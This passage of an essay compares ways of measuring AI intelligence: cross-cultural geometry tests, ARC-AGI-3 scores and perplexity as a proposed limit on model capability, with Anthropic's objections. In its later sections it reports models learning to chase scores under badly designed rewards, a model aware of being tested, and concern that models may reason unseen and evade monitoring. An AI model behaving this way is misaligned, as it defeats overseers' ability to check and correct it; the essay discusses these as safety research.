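The cross-cultural evidence is strongest for geometry. In 2006 Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard and colleagues tested the Mundurukú, an Indigenous people in the Brazilian Amazon whose language has few geometrical words. Participants saw six pictures at a time, five of which shared a property such as parallel lines, and pointed to the odd one out. They were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with the one in six expected by chance. American children did about as well and had trouble with many of the same pictures. American adults did better, so schooling or culture probably helps.

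A later study provides similar evidence. In 2021 Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues asked people to find the odd shape among six quadrilaterals. French adults, French kindergarten children and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling all found this easier when the shapes were regular, like squares. Baboons that had learned the task showed no such advantage.

However, the Mundurukú did poorly on pictures that involved rotations and mirror images, which are common in ARC puzzles. The evidence that number skills are universal is weaker still. The Mundurukú have number words only up to about five. In a 2004 study by Pierre Pica and colleagues, they compared large clouds of dots nearly as well as French adults but struggled with exact subtraction once the starting number passed four or five. Spelke's core system for number covers exact numbers only up to three or four and rough estimates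 beyond that. Chollet's puzzles use quantities up to about ten, so some puzzles require a skill with exact numbers that most people learn but some never do.

People who have core knowledge may not apply it to coloured squares on a screen. When Luria showed villagers circles, they saw coins and moons. ARC Prize can't settle how much this matters with its own testers, about 400 people in San Diego for ARC-AGI-2 and a group in San Francisco for ARC-AGI-3, because Californians are used to screens. Giving the games to Mundurukú adults, with time to get used to the controls, would be a much better test of whether the games rely only on shared knowledge.

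The best AI systems are close to solving ARC-AGI-3. Leading models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026. In November, ARC Prize verified that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

Neither score fully measures intelligence as Chollet defined it, because neither accounts for how much a player practised beforehand. A developer could raise a model's score by training it on a million similar games, with no deduction for the extra experience. To apply the full definition, ARC Prize would have to know what was in each model's training data and decide how to compare it with a human childhood.

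### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of N places, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or just loss.

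On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques draw on the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. He published OpenAI's figures, which Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced solutions to a series of open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

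Pachocki argues that models quickly reach top scores on tests of particular skills, whereas perplexity has remained the same measure for years. He expects new abilities that will change the field to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a count of training operations does not. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

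On November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it, but they think the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

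The comparison with IQ is misleading in one respect, because an IQ score measures a person against other people, while perplexity has no human scale. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models, which could do very little of anyone's job. So perplexity alone can't show how much smarter than people a model is. Somebody has to link each perplexity value to something else, such as whether human monitoring still works.

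### Which texts and which languages

A perplexity score depends on the text that the model has to predict. OpenAI used a fixed collection of its own source code, and a score on that code is little evidence of how well a model predicts a Swahili newspaper. Anthropic responded with figures on different data, detailed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on that data, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code. Comparing these losses directly, despite the different data, would make Claude 1 look far better than a model released more than three years later.

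A common collection of texts would fix this, but someone would have to choose the languages. Suppose two models have the following losses.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Swahili text | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Average, 95% English | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Average, half English | 1.20 | 1.05 |

P is ahead on the mostly English collection, and Q is ahead on the balanced one. A limit of 0.90 on the first collection would stop P and allow Q, while a limit of 1.10 on the second would do the opposite. The choice of language shares therefore affects the result, as the choice of reference machine does in universal intelligence.

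Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. In the earlier example, three tokens had a joint probability of 1/64, which gives a perplexity of 4. If another model splits the same text into six tokens and gives the whole text the same probability, its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, or 2, although its prediction is no better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) notes a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new way of splitting text introduced with GPT-4o.

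Many models split Telugu into far more tokens than English, which makes loss per token hard to compare between the two. Loss per byte has a similar problem, because a Telugu character normally takes three bytes and an English letter one. A better method is to compare the total loss on translations of the same text, as Sabrina Mielke and colleagues did in 2019 with the Bible and proceedings of the European Parliament. This makes languages easier to compare, though both collections reflect European religion and politics more than Indian village life.

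### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and use its knowledge. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

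| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Pachocki concedes this weakness, according to Cornelißen.

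Kaplan also objects that a limit would give companies a reason to make their loss look worse. They could change how training ends, or add other goals to it, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this wouldn't hurt the company's business. To lower a capability score, however, it would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, which auditors could more easily catch.

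He also expects a limit on loss to push companies towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic has thousands of reward environments where this could happen. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's automated audit gave four models trained in the same period misalignment scores of 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, with the larger models getting lower scores, which are better. This evidence is thin because it covers only four models, and Kaplan admits that the best-scoring one, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware of being tested.

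OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as models get better at prediction, they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, but argues that the monitoring models will improve too. The companies therefore disagree about which stage of training is riskier, and four audit scores are not enough to settle the question. Whichever stage is riskier, the comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 is enough to make the case against using loss alone.

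It is also hard to decide where to put a limit because nobody knows how low loss can go. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.65, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than half of the avoidable loss. If the lowest possible loss is 0.30, the same fall removes only 13%.

### Neutrality, gaming and harm

| | Universal intelligence | ARC-AGI-3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main choice | Reference machine | Which knowledge to assume | Texts, languages and tokens |
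| Practicality | Only rough approximations | Needs new private games | Cheap, and available early |
| Gaming | Choose a favourable machine | Practise on similar games | Make loss look worse |
| Relevance to harm | Very indirect | Indirect | Early sign of general ability |

Universal intelligence has the least cultural content, but its neutrality has little practical use when the choice of machine can rank a button-presser highest. ARC-AGI-3 is considerably more neutral than an American bar examination, and researchers can check its assumptions with people in other countries. A perplexity score on English text or Californian source code could be as culturally specific as an examination, although perplexity sounds the most technical of the three measures. Designers of a perplexity test can reduce this specificity by publishing a separate score for each language, which takes almost no extra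 work.

None of these measures is direct evidence of danger. GPT-6 Astra's successful attack on a browser was far better evidence of a threat to cybersecurity than any puzzle score. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. The index brings back the problem of choosing and weighting tasks. Loss is still worth tracking because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning teaches a model to act on what it knows, so they have time to prepare tests for hacking and weapons.
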